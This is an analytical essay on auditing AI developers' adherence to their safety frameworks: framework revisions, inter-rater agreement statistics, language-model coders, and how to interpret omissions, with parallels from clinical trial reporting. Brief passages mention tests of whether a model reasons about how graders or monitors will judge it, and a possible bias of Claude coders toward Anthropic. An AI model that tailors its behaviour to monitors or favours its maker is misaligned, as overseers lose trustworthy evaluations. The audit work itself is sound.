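An adherence audit has to account for Anthropic having two frameworks. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) dates the Frontier Compliance Framework, the one for SB 53, to 19 December 2025. In announcing it, Anthropic called the RSP its voluntary policy and argued that the law prevents companies from abandoning such commitments "quietly". Anthropic rewrote the RSP two months later, but the law's rules on revising a compliance framework did not apply to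 that rewrite because the RSP was voluntary.

Anthropic explained at length why it was giving up its unilateral commitment to pause. But 27 of the 86 material changes were silent even by Zhu's lenient measure. Anthropic removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It also dropped its plans for security audits from the RSP. Zhu found related but less specific wording in the compliance framework, but nothing in Anthropic's account that connected the two.

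In RSP 3.0, Anthropic promises to record differences from the previous text in the policy's changelog. The changelog entry for version 3.0 describes a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to a blog post. According to Zhu's list, Anthropic has published redlines for five of the RSP's eight revisions, but not for version 3.0. A redline of a complete rewrite might be almost unreadable, so a table matching old commitments to new ones would have been more useful.

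Anthropic's compliance framework is harder to trace. Its changelog lists four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Zhu found that the first three were no longer on the portal that hosts it. Anthropic published its card for Claude Opus 4.6 by 10 February 2026, when the first version applied, and revised the risk tiers in all four categories three weeks later. Anyone checking that card against the first version now needs a copy someone else saved.

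Later revisions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* changed what a system card may have to contain. Under version 3.0, when Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any in its latest Risk Report, it must publish a discussion of how the model changes the report's analysis, in the system card or elsewhere. By July, version 3.4 had changed the comparison to cover every model whose relevant risks Anthropic had already analysed publicly, including in a system card.

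Suppose Anthropic releases a much stronger model after a Risk Report and analyses its risks in the system card, then releases another that is only slightly stronger. If Anthropic publishes no new analysis for the later model, it breaches version 3.0 but complies with version 3.4. The new rule sensibly avoids repetition. The closest changelog entry, for version 3.3, is "refines our approach to off-cycle updates", which doesn't show whether the duty grew or shrank. A careful reader could find out from the redline Anthropic published with that version.

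### Cards change too

OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra system card on 3 September 2026 and keeps a dated change log at the top. The changes include much more than the appendices on other products that it added later that month.

On 9 September, OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model, and expanded its discussion of their limitations. It also added examples to the section on whether the model reasons about how graders or monitors will judge it, and removed a chart comparing metrics from that section, "to reduce confusion". On 22 September, it corrected Astra's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. It also updated some of its alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix.

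The code for a commitment can therefore depend on when the auditor reads the card. If a framework required a developer to explain the limits of its alignment tests, an auditor might reasonably have coded Astra's card "partly reported" on 3 September and "reported" six days later. The code for a promise to publish the comparison in the deleted chart could have changed from "reported" to "absent".

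OpenAI's log is good practice, especially compared with xAI's unannounced edit to the Grok 4 card. But the log omits the deleted chart and the old HealthBench scores, so a reader needs the original card to see how much changed. OpenAI also warns that its scores for older models may come from later versions of those models, so a score for GPT-5.6 Sol in the Astra card can differ from the one in Sol's own card even if both are correct.

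### What trial registries keep

Some clinical trial registries keep every edit to an entry, so earlier versions aren't lost. Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, used these histories to study 1,746 published randomised trials that German university medical centres completed between 2009 and 2017. They compared each trial's primary outcomes at four points: its start, its end, the publication of its results, and the latest version of its registry entry.

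In 393 trials (23 per cent), the investigators changed a primary outcome in the registry after the trial began. In 142 of these, they made a major change, meaning they added or dropped a primary outcome or swapped it with a secondary one. In 131 trials, they changed the entry after the results were published.

The team then compared the latest entry with the published article for a random sample of 292 trials.

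| What the comparison found | Trials |
|---|---|
| The article differs from the latest entry | 120 (41%) |
| The article matches the latest entry, but the history contains a change | 41 (14%) |
| No change at any point | 131 (45%) |

A researcher who read only the latest entries would have missed the changes in 41 of the 161 trials that had them, about a quarter. Most of the missed changes were minor, but 13 trials had major ones. An auditor who compares an old system card with the current framework makes the same mistake, since the developer may have later edited its promise to fit what it did.

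Only two of the 161 articles mentioned that an outcome had changed. Disclosure was more common in *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications*, a smaller study of COVID-19 trials. In that study, 19 of 87 registry entries had a changed primary outcome, and the publications justified eight of those changes.

Many revisions are not necessarily a bad sign. Among clinical trials, 47 per cent of those sponsored by industry changed their registry entries, compared with 14 per cent of others, and Holst and colleagues suggest that the difference could reflect better reporting. Similarly, having nine labelled versions of its RSP does not make Anthropic less reliable than a company that published one framework in 2025 and never revised it.

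AI has no registry that keeps these histories automatically, so Zhu had to take fourteen files from the Internet Archive, a non-profit that saves copies of web pages. Version numbers are also unreliable, because Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a file without changing its number. Most of the edits were trivial, such as a corrected surname. But in March 2025 Meta deleted the words "match or" from the scope of its version 1.1, so the framework no longer covered models that only match the frontier.

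### Choosing the version

The fairest rule is to judge each commitment by the text in force when it fell due. A commitment to run a test normally falls due on the day of the test, or on the deadline if the developer missed it. A commitment to publish a result with a new model falls due on the day of release. An auditor may therefore need two versions of a framework to judge one model. If Anthropic had tested a model in January 2026 and released it in March, the auditor would check the testing against RSP 2.2 and the reporting against RSP 3.0.

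The auditor should date each framework version from when it took effect, which may be later than when it was published, and score separate frameworks separately. The copy of the system card from release day shows what the developer reported on time, and a copy from a fixed audit date shows what it had reported by then. Each file is worth saving with its date and a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that can be used to detect later changes.

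Revising a rule does not change what the company had promised at the time. If the developer says the old rule was unworkable, that may be a good reason to change it for the next model, and the auditor can record the reason beside the code. Medical researchers have used more than one convention for handling revisions. Chan's team followed amendments to a trial's protocol, while the COMPare team looked for a plan dated before the trial began and accepted later changes if the authors declared them.

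Readers may prefer another rule, so the auditor should also score the card under the next version of the framework and publish both results. Suppose the earlier version contains 20 applicable reporting commitments and the card fulfils 13. The developer then deletes four commitments, one of which the card had fulfilled, and turns two unfulfilled ones into permissions. It also adds two commitments that the card already fulfils.

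| Text applied to the same card | Commitments | Reported in full | Strict rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier framework | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| Later framework | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| Only commitments that did not change | 14 | 12 | 86% |

The score rises by 23 percentage points although the card is unchanged. The auditor should report 65 per cent as the main result, give 88 per cent beside it, and list the commitments that account for the difference. If the two rates are close and few individual codes change, the choice of framework version hardly matters.

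The unchanged commitments are also the fairest basis for comparing a developer's cards over time. If the following year's card reports 12 of the same 14 commitments, the developer's reporting on them has not improved, even if its score against its current framework has risen from 65 to 88 per cent.

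## Whether independent readers reach the same codes

Fixing the framework version settles which promises apply to a model, but two careful readers can still code the same system card differently. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, found that 39 per cent of the AI documents they studied gave separate scores for subgroups of a test's questions. Their two readers disagreed so often that the figure could have been as low as 14 per cent or as high as 51 per cent, depending on how the disputed cases were resolved.

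An audit should therefore measure how often its readers agree before anyone quotes its adherence rate. Several statistics measure agreement, and they can give very different values for the same codes.

### Five measures of agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement (Po), the share of items to which both readers gave the same code. It was 75.6 percent in Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments. Some of that agreement could be luck, since two people who awarded points by tossing a coin would agree about half the time.

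Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (Po − Pe) ÷ (1 − Pe)

Pe is the agreement expected by chance. It is calculated by multiplying the share of items to which the first reader gave a code by the second reader's share for that code, then adding the results for all the codes. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. The companies in Wang's study earned 53 per cent of the points, so Pe was about 0.50 and kappa about 0.51, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

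Plain kappa counts every disagreement equally. That is too harsh for ordered codes, since "reported" is closer to "partly reported" than to "absent". Weighted kappa uses the same formula but gives partial credit for smaller disagreements. With three codes, linear weights give half credit for a disagreement of one step, and quadratic weights give three-quarters.

The choice of weights can change kappa considerably. Suppose two readers each code 50 of 100 commitments as reported, 30 as partly reported and 20 as absent. They agree on 76, and their codes for the other 24 are one step apart. Kappa is 0.61 without weights, 0.71 with linear weights and 0.80 with quadratic weights. "Contradicted" and "not applicable" do not fit on this scale. Angulo and colleagues treated "not applicable" as a separate code and gave no credit when only one reader used it, which is sensible because that code changes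 the denominator of the adherence rate.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − Do ÷ De

Do is the disagreement the readers showed, and De is the disagreement expected if all their codes were shuffled at random. Alpha is useful when there are more than two readers or when some readers skipped items. Krippendorff sets 0.667 as the lowest alpha that supports even tentative conclusions.

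Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term, Pe. It is the sum of π(1 − π) over the codes, divided by K − 1, where π is the average share of items that the readers gave a particular code and K is the number of codes. With two codes, Pe is 2π(1 − π), which is 0.5 when the codes are evenly split and shrinks as one becomes more common than the other. AC2 is the weighted version of AC1.

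| Measure | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Always worth giving, but never enough alone |
| Cohen's kappa | Two readers, unordered codes, each code fairly common |
| Weighted kappa | Two readers and ordered codes, with the weights stated |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Several readers, or gaps in the coding |
| Gwet's AC1 or AC2 | One code dominates; best given beside kappa |

### When nearly every code is the same

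Suppose two readers code 100 commitments as either reported or absent. They agree that 85 are reported and that 5 are absent, and they disagree about 10, with each reader calling 5 of those reported. Agreement is 0.90. Each reader has coded 90 items as reported and 10 as absent, so for kappa

Pe = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

For AC1, Pe is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.18, which gives an AC1 of 0.88. Alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa. If the readers had agreed on 45 reported and 45 absent commitments, with the same 10 disagreements, both kappa and AC1 would be 0.80. The table shows the results for splits between these two and for the extreme case.

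| Both "reported" | Both "absent" | Disagreements | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 65 | 25 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| 75 | 15 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| 85 | 5 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 0.90 | −0.05 | 0.89 |

The physician Alvan Feinstein and the statistician Domenic Cicchetti described this problem in a 1990 paper called *High agreement but low kappa*. It especially affects adherence audits, because their data are usually lopsided. Developers mostly promise what they expect to deliver, so most codes for a careful company will be "reported". Outside checklists often produce mostly "not reported" codes, since experts include items because authors neglect them. Cards from one company also tend to follow a template, so an item is likely to be in all of them or in none.

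*High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) describes three readers who classified 57 clinical trials by whether the investigators had randomised individuals or whole communities. Nearly all the trials had randomised individuals, and one reader never used the code for communities. Agreement was 84 per cent, yet kappa was 0.04, while AC1 was 0.88. AC1 can never be higher than the agreement it is calculated from, so the 84 per cent must be the share of trials on which all three readers agreed. Any two readers agreed on about 89 per cent on average. A report on more than two readers should state whether its figure is the agreement among all of them or the average between pairs.

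Zec and colleagues conclude that AC1 might always be appropriate. Gwet's argument for it, according to *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, is that kappa's chance term uses all the ratings and so is a poor estimate of how often readers agree by luck. If 90 per cent of commitments are reported, two readers who both code a commitment as reported have probably not been guessing.

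For an audit meant to find omissions, AC1 alone would make the coding look more reliable than it is. In the 85-and-5 example, at least one reader coded 15 commitments as absent, but the readers agreed on only 5 of them. If one reader reported that a company had omitted ten commitments, the other would confirm only half. Kappa's low value reflects this disagreement. AC1 is highest in the last row of the table, even though the readers there never agreed that something was missing.

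In a companion paper, Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed measuring agreement separately for each code. The measure is twice the number of items on which both readers used the code, divided by the total number of times the two readers used it. In the 85-and-5 example, this gives 170/180, or 94 per cent, for "reported" and 10/20, or 50 per cent, for "absent". These two figures describe the result better than either kappa or AC1.

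None of these summaries shows whether one reader is more generous than the other. If all 10 disagreements ran the same way, one reader would put the company's adherence at 95 per cent and the other at 85. Kappa would rise slightly, from 0.44 to 0.46, even though the disagreement would matter more. Feinstein and Cicchetti called this a second paradox. An auditor can address it by publishing the adherence rate from each reader's codes.

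### Two readers, 38 AI documents

Angulo and colleagues provide the most thorough measurement so far of agreement on documents like system cards. They studied benchmark contamination, which happens when information about a test's answers reaches a model during training or the test itself and inflates its score. They selected 41 documents and excluded three, leaving 12 system cards, 19 papers introducing benchmarks and 7 third-party evaluation reports.

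Two readers who had not helped design the study read the documents separately, using a written manual. For each document, they were to find the first capability score in the main text and answer eight questions about how well the document described that test. They coded each answer as fully stated, mentioned without the required detail, absent, or not applicable. The main agreement figures come from 29 documents that both readers coded after a pilot.

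| What the document should state | Same code | Weighted kappa | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores for subgroups of questions | 45% | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| The software, budget and attempts used in testing | 48% | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| Whether the questions were in the training data | 69% | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| Whether the questions' source material was in the training data | 79% | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| Whether the model could find answers during the test | 55% | 0.24 | 0.50 |
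| Whether others can generate new versions of the test | 59% | 0.35 | 0.69 |

The median weighted kappa for the eight questions was only 0.21. When the team pooled the codes for all eight, it rose to 0.46, although the readers had not agreed any more often. Observed weighted agreement was 0.759 either way. Expected agreement fell from 0.693 to 0.554, and the formula turned that fall into a higher score:

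(0.759 − 0.693) ÷ (1 − 0.693) = 0.21

(0.759 − 0.554) ÷ (1 − 0.554) = 0.46

Pooling has this effect because the usual answer differs from question to question. Suppose two readers check 100 cards for a promise that developers nearly always keep. They agree on "reported" for 90 cards and disagree on the other 10, with each reader coding five of those as "reported", so kappa is −0.05. They then check the same cards for a promise that developers nearly always break. This time they agree on "not reported" for 90 cards and disagree on the other 10 in the same way, so kappa is again −0.05. If they pool all 200 codes, kappa rises to 0.80. The readers have shown that they know which promise developers usually keep, but not that they can tell which cards are the exceptions to either. A single kappa for a whole audit can hide this, which is why Angulo and colleagues treat the figures for individual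 questions as their result.

The low kappas mean different things. For source material, nearly every code was "absent" and AC2 was high, so the readers may well be reliable on that question, but there were too few positive cases to tell. For subgroup scores and access to answers during the test, the codes were mixed, and AC2 still fell below the 0.6 threshold the team had set in advance.

The readers often disagreed about whether a question applied at all. On the question about access to answers during the test, 18 disagreements remained after the team sent both readers the same clarification. Ten of these were about whether the model could reach any information outside itself. Neither reader applied the rule consistently. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was also about whether a duty applied.

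Readers also had trouble distinguishing full answers from partial ones. In 11 documents, one reader gave credit for identifying the testing setup while the other marked it as missing, and the adjudicator coded all 11 as partial. Pooled kappa rose from 0.46 to 0.56 when the team merged "fully stated" with "mentioned", but only to 0.49 when it merged "mentioned" with "absent". This suggests that the lenient rate in an adherence audit will be more reliable than the strict one, because the strict rate depends on the distinction readers find hardest to make.

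The readers also disagreed about which benchmark to code. They named the same one as the document's first capability score in only 25 of 35 documents, so some of their disagreement in the other ten may come from choosing different benchmarks. Auditors face the same problem when they split a safety framework into commitments, and they should check separately whether two people produce the same list.

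Readers gave system cards the same code 75 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for the other two types of document. The cards also disclosed the least, and none of the 12 fully answered any of the eight questions. Readers can easily agree about documents that leave most things out, so it is unclear whether they would agree as often on a card that reported more.

This study had only one pair of readers, so it cannot show whether they disagreed because the manual was vague or because they think differently. The team planned to have each reader recode five documents, which would have helped, but only one did. That reader's two sets of codes had a weighted kappa of 0.84, which suggests that even a perfect manual would not produce a kappa of 1. But five documents recoded by one person are weak evidence of how high kappa could go.

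Most other work on AI documents gives less evidence that independent readers agree. Reed and colleagues published no agreement statistic for their STREAM scores. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.79 for a scoring form applied to eight papers, but the second reader scored only three of them. The two readers agreed on 83 per cent of the 24 codes that could be compared. Even if those codes were independent of each other, the true agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 64 to 93 per cent. Navaie acknowledges this and presents the figure only as evidence that someone else can use the form.

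### The items that medical readers dispute

For two decades, medical researchers have measured how well independent readers agree on individual checklist items. Two of the most detailed studies are about STARD, a guideline for reporting studies of how well a diagnostic test detects a disease.

In *Reproducibility of the STARD checklist*, Smidt, Rutjes and colleagues (2006) had pairs of readers score 32 articles, settle their differences and repeat the exercise almost two years later. In *STARD 2015 was reproducible in a large set of studies on glaucoma*, Virgili, Michelessi and colleagues (2017) used a later version of the checklist on 106 glaucoma articles and compared a senior reader with three junior ones. The table gives agreement on the closest matching items, although the wording changed between versions.

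| What the article should report | Smidt: agreement | Smidt: kappa | Virgili: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of the study | 100% | 1.00 | 90% (with setting and location) |
| Severity of the disease in the patients | 63% | 0.23 | 92% |
| How the authors handled missing data | 66% (with indeterminate results) | 0.25 | 62% |
| Why they chose the reference test | 69% | 0.37 | 86% |
| A table comparing the two tests' results | 75% | 0.33 | 97% |
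| What the findings mean for practice | 94% | −0.03 | 67% |

Readers agree most on things they can find by searching, such as a date, a registration number or a diagram. They agree less on reasons and explanations, where they must decide how much is enough. In a system card, they would likewise agree more on the number of questions in a test than on whether the company had adequately explained its reasons for releasing the model.

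The prevalence problem also explains the −0.03. Nearly every article in Smidt's sample discussed what its findings meant for practice, and the two assessments differed on only 2 of the 32 articles. Virgili's version of the item also covered the test's intended use, which authors often left unclear, and only a third of the articles satisfied it.

Disease severity was the item Smidt's readers agreed on least, but it was among those with better agreement in Virgili's study. Smidt's articles covered diseases ranging from stroke to cancer, and the team had no rule for what counted as describing severity in each one. Virgili's team worked only on glaucoma and wrote guidance for it after trying the checklist on five studies. Smidt and colleagues had predicted that a narrower subject would allow more precise rules. An auditor could similarly write separate guidance for biology and cybersecurity commitments.

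Agreement also depended on the reader's background. Over all items, kappa with the senior reader was 0.93 for an eye doctor in training who had studied diagnostic research, 0.70 for a glaucoma specialist with little such training, and 0.55 for a pharmacology researcher. The pharmacology researcher and the senior reader agreed on missing data for only 7 of 36 studies, so far below a coin toss that they must have been applying different rules. Checking some commitments in system cards likewise takes readers who know the subject, although anyone can check whether a card contains a risk tier.

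When Smidt's readers coded the same articles again after two years, they matched their own earlier codes 82 or 83 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than they matched each other (81 per cent). If each reader had been consistent but the two had disagreed, they would probably have been interpreting the checklist differently. Because they also changed their own codes, and on the same items they disagreed about, Smidt and colleagues attributed the disagreement to unclear writing in the articles.

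They also calculated that an article's total had to change by at least 4.7 of the 25 items (19 per cent of the checklist) before anyone could be confident that the difference was more than measurement error. The error shrinks when researchers average over many articles, but someone comparing a company's latest system card with its previous one has only two documents. If system cards are as hard to score as these articles, a rise from 60 to 70 per cent could easily be measurement error.

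Smidt's overall kappa of 0.70 is higher than the median for individual items, which was about 0.56, so pooling has probably inflated the agreement in this study too. *Reporting quality of randomized controlled trials in otolaryngology* gives only overall figures for its two readers, agreement of 0.87 and a kappa of 0.32, which don't show which items they disagreed on. In *Quality of Reporting of Randomized Clinical Trials in Tai Chi Interventions*, kappa was at least 0.8 for 95 per cent of the items. The two items below 0.8 were where the investigators collected the data and who assigned patients to groups. But the second reader checked only 10 articles, so a single changed code could change an item's kappa a lot.

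### Language models as readers

A language model can code hundreds of commitments cheaply and repeatedly, but an auditor still has to check the quality of its codes.

In Zhu's study of framework revisions, three fresh runs of the model that did the first coding agreed closely with each other on whether a change was material (alpha between 0.92 and 0.94). Two other models coded a sample of fifty changes. They agreed closely with Zhu's final codes on whether a change was material (alphas of 0.94 and 1.00), but less closely on whether the developer had announced it, partly announced it or kept silent (0.59 and 0.60, both below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667).

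Almost all of that disagreement was about whether something was "announced" or "partly announced". When Zhu merged those two codes, the share of answers on which the models matched Zhu rose from 76 to 94 per cent. Angulo's human readers had most trouble with a similar distinction, between a full and a partial statement, so the difficulty seems to come more from the category than from whether the reader is a human or a model.

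Zhu's study also shows the prevalence problem. When fresh copies of the model recoded 249 disputed changes without seeing the earlier codes, their judgements of whether a change was material matched Zhu's 93 per cent of the time. Alpha was only 0.43 because nearly all the changes were material.

Every run of the checks began with the same list of commitments, so none tested whether another reader would have split the frameworks into the same commitments. Zhu, quoting Krippendorff, calls how to make this split the decision that most shapes such a study and is least visible in its results. No human coded anything independently of Zhu, who also designed the rules, held the hypothesis and settled the disputes. Zhu calls this the study's most consequential limitation and has released the materials so that someone else can do the coding.

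All the models were versions of Claude, and Claude's maker, Anthropic, was one of the companies under study. Its two revisions contain 165 of the 392 material changes used to calculate the headline rates. On the strict measure, 62 per cent of Anthropic's changes were silent, compared with 66 per cent for the other companies. On the lenient measure, the figures were 24 and 35 per cent. Anthropic published much longer explanations than most of the others, which may account for the difference. There is no sign that Claude favoured its maker, but a check using only Claude models could not have revealed such a bias.

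One precaution is to use models from several companies. *TACT* (2026) describes a method in which three models from different companies code every item independently, then respond to criticism of their codes. Human researchers set aside a sample, code it without seeing the models' answers, and compare the results. In one application, two researchers sorted 67 sets of survey responses from software developers by how much autonomy the developers gave AI. The researchers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.94 and with the models at 0.95. That task had four or five codes with fixed rules, so it was probably easier than deciding whether a system card has given "key information".

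Using several models helps less when the audit covers all the leading developers, because each model's maker is then being audited. An auditor can still look for favouritism by having every model score every company. Suppose Claude scores Anthropic's adherence at 70 per cent and OpenAI's at 60, while a GPT model scores them at 64 and 62. Anthropic leads by 10 points in Claude's scores but by only 2 in the GPT model's. Claude may be scoring Anthropic too high, or the GPT model may be scoring OpenAI too high, and human readers would have to reread the disputed passages to find out.

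Models can also assist human readers without deciding the codes. For *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), three people each coded insurers' positions on AI risks. Claude and GPT models found sources and suggested how the rules might apply, but only the human decisions counted. All three people may still accept the same suggestion, and their agreement would then partly reflect the model's influence. It would be safer for readers to record a code before seeing any suggestion.

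### From pilot to published codes

These studies support a fairly definite procedure, which begins with a pilot on documents left out of the main agreement figures. In *Reporting quality of surgical randomised controlled trials in head and neck cancer*, two readers at first agreed on 65.8 per cent of their codes. Agreement rose to 73.0 per cent after they wrote a guideline, and to 92.0 per cent in ten papers they scored after revising it.

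It helps to decide before the pilot how much agreement is enough. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) set a minimum kappa of 0.7 for coding AI conversations and missed it on one category. The paper then required a quotation for one of the codes, made another the default in unclear cases and added a code for borderline ones. Kappa for that category was then 0.74 and 0.72 on the two models studied. A default code makes agreement easier but pushes the results in one direction. An auditor who codes unclear items as "absent" will get a lower adherence rate, and should tell readers so.

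The rules for partial fulfilment and for "not applicable" need the most work. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, turned each checklist item into yes-or-no questions. They counted an item as reported if every answer was yes, partly reported if some were, and not reported if none were. With these rules, two readers of 74 trial reports reached an overall kappa of 0.81. For a promise to publish "the scope of testing", an auditor might similarly ask whether the card names the tests, identifies the model version and gives the dates. For "not applicable", the auditor can note beside each commitment's trigger what evidence would show that the model met it.

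After the pilot, the auditor freezes the rules, and two people code every card separately. Medical researchers often double-code only a sample. *A Systematic Evaluation of the Impact of STRICTA and CONSORT Recommendations* (Prady, Richmond and colleagues, 2008) double-coded 19 of 90 papers on acupuncture trials. There are few enough system cards to double-code them all, and a sample would give a very uncertain kappa. Prady's team also blacked out the dates, journals and authors' names on one reader's copies. Hiding the developer's name in a system card would be harder, because the products and thresholds also identify the developer, but an auditor could do it for short extracts.

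The auditor should calculate and save the agreement figures before anyone discusses a disputed code, because discussion is meant to resolve disagreements and leaves agreement close to perfect. The auditor should publish percent agreement, kappa and AC1 for each commitment or type of commitment, and report agreement on "absent" separately. A commitment that applies to only a handful of cards has too little data for its own statistic, so the auditor can group it with similar commitments or print both readers' codes.

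In Angulo's study, a co-author who had coded nothing then adjudicated the 98 disputed codes in random order, without seeing running totals, and recorded a reason for each decision. In the 88 disputes where both codes were on the scale, the adjudicator chose the higher code 50 times and the lower code 37 times. Publishing that tally lets people check whether the adjudicator favored higher or lower codes. The auditor can also publish the adherence rate from each reader's codes beside the final rate, to show how much the result depended on the adjudicator.

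If models do any of the coding, human readers should code a sample of each type of judgement in the audit without seeing the models' answers. The sample should include plenty of the rarer codes, since a random sample might contain hardly any absences. The final code for a company's card should never depend on that company's own model.

The developer should see the codes last, with the quotations behind them, and have a fixed period to object. Zhu promises to correct any code that a developer shows to be wrong. Such comments catch real errors, but companies have no reason to point out mistakes in their favour. If an audit of 100 commitments contains five errors in each direction, the errors cancel out, and a company that points out only the five that hurt it will raise its score by 5 percentage points once they are corrected. Inviting critics to comment over the same period would help to balance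 this. The auditor can then publish every objection and every changed code, and leave the original agreement figures unchanged.

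## What it means when a system card says nothing

Readers can agree that a promised test is missing from a system card without knowing whether the developer ran it. The omission has five likely explanations, and each leaves different evidence.

| What happened | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| The developer did not run the test | Its own statement that it skipped the test, or complete internal records with no trace of one |
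| It ran the test and left out the result | Test records, or a later publication that dates the test before the release |
| It withheld the result for security | A marked redaction with a reason, or a statement from an outside body that has seen the result |
| It reported the result in another document | That document, if it covers the same version of the model |
| It did not owe the result for this model | The trigger in the framework, and facts showing that the model did not meet it |

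An outsider can often find the other document or check the trigger. If neither explains the gap and the card has no marked redaction, the developer most likely skipped the test or left out the result. Both cases get the code "absent", so the reporting rate is the same either way. The difference matters for safety because a developer that skipped the test may not know what its model can do.

When xAI released Grok 4 without a system card in July 2025, critics claimed that the company had done no safety testing. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, denied this. He said that xAI had run "dangerous capability evals", according to Fortune, but gave no details of the results. If he was right, xAI had results at release that it did not publish. But he was not an independent source, and he did not name the tests, so nobody could match them to particular commitments.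 xAI published its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) in August. A late card proves that testing came before release only if it gives the dates of the tests.

### Good methods that papers did not mention

Medical researchers have studied the same problem by checking what investigators did when their papers did not report it. Much of this work concerns allocation concealment, which means keeping the people who enrol patients from knowing which treatment the next patient will get. Otherwise, they could steer healthier patients towards one treatment. Trials with unclear or inadequate concealment exaggerate a treatment's effect by 20 to 30 per cent on average. Reviewers of the evidence on a drug therefore need to know whether a trial lacked concealment when its paper does not mention it.

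*Bad reporting does not mean bad methods for randomised trials* (Soares, Daniels and colleagues, 2004) compared papers with protocols for every completed phase III trial run since 1968 by the Radiation Therapy Oncology Group, a publicly funded network of American and Canadian cancer centres. The group had published 56 of its 59 trials, in 58 papers.

| Method | In the trials' records | In the papers |
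|---|---|---|
| Allocation concealment | 100% | 41% |
| Sample size calculated in advance | 76% | 16% |
| Patients analysed in the group to which they were assigned | 83% | 69% |
| Clearly defined end points | 76% | 10% |
| Acceptable error rates set in advance | 74% | 10% |
| Account of patients who dropped out | 91% | 91% |

For most of these methods, a reader who took an omission as proof of a bad trial would usually have been wrong. But these trials were unusually well run. The group put each protocol through several stages of review, and a central office assigned the treatments. Soares and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not represent trials in general. The group's own statistical office also verified the data, and two of its staff were among the study's authors.

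Devereaux and colleagues (2004), in *An observational study found that authors of randomized controlled trials …*, asked investigators from 105 published trials about their methods, and 98 replied. More than half of those 98 had published papers that did not mention whether the trial used concealment of randomization. Of the investigators who had left it out, 96 per cent said they had used it.

Their answers about blinding were much more mixed. When a paper did not mention whether the people assessing the outcomes knew which treatment each patient had received, 79 per cent of authors said the assessors had not known. When a paper did not mention whether the patients knew, only 20 per cent said the patients had not known. Authors probably mention blinding patients whenever they do it, because it makes a trial more convincing, so when a paper doesn't mention it, the patients usually knew. An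 omission can therefore mean that one method was used and another was not, even within the same paper.

### Protocols that were silent too

*Comparison of descriptions of allocation concealment in trial protocols* (Pildal, Chan and colleagues, 2005) re-examined the 102 Danish trials that Chan's team had used to study selective reporting. Under strict criteria, the published papers left concealment unclear for 96 of the trials. The protocols showed that 15 of these trials (16 per cent) had planned adequate concealment and one had planned an inadequate method. The protocols for the other 80 were also unclear.

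Strict criteria required envelopes containing the assignments to be opaque, sealed and numbered in sequence. Looser criteria required only sealed envelopes. Under the looser criteria, 83 trials had papers that were unclear about concealment, and the protocols showed adequate concealment for 33 of them (40 per cent). Under both sets of criteria, reading the protocol usually didn't settle whether concealment was adequate.

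Pildal and colleagues also describe two surveys of investigators, one by Hill's team and one by Liberati's, which reached very different answers.

| Study | Source | Trials with unclear papers | Adequate concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | Protocols and trial records | 34 papers | 100% |
| Devereaux | Telephone interviews | 56 | 96% |
| Hill | Questionnaire | 32 | 78% |
| Pildal, loose criteria | Protocols | 83 | 40% |
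| Liberati | Telephone interviews | 47 | 23% |
| Pildal, strict criteria | Protocols | 96 | 16% |

Part of the gap comes from what each team accepted as adequate. Soares and colleagues accepted central randomisation, in which an office away from the clinic assigns the treatments. Seventeen of the Danish trials also used it, but none met Pildal's strict criteria. For example, none described how the sequence was hidden from the central staff. The same trial could therefore count as adequate in one study and unclear in the other.

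The samples also differed. Few trials get the review that the radiation group gave its protocols, and Devereaux's trials came from more prestigious journals than the Danish trials did. Protocols may also omit routine precautions that investigators took, which would make Pildal's figures too low. Interviews are likely to give figures that are too high, because investigators may not admit to a serious flaw. Devereaux's team argued that authors who admitted to a lack of blinding would be honest about concealment too. Pildal and colleagues replied that blinding is sometimes impossible, whereas failing to conceal the allocation is "inexcusable" and so harder to admit. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* supports this distinction, since it describes concealment as always achievable.

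The Danish result is weaker evidence of bad methods than it first appears. Of the 96 trials whose papers were unclear, the protocols showed adequate plans for 15 and an inadequate plan for one. Depending on the other 80, the share with adequate plans could be anywhere from 16 to 99 per cent. Pildal and colleagues write that their result fits, but does not prove, the view that unclear reporting often reflects poor safeguards.

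Some reviewers now leave the question open when a study doesn't report something. Half the exercise studies reviewed in *Dietary Supplements and Oxidative Stress Management in Young Adults Following Intensive Exercise* did not specify how they had concealed the allocation of participants to groups. The review treats this as a reason for concern about bias, but not as confirmation that concealment was inadequate.

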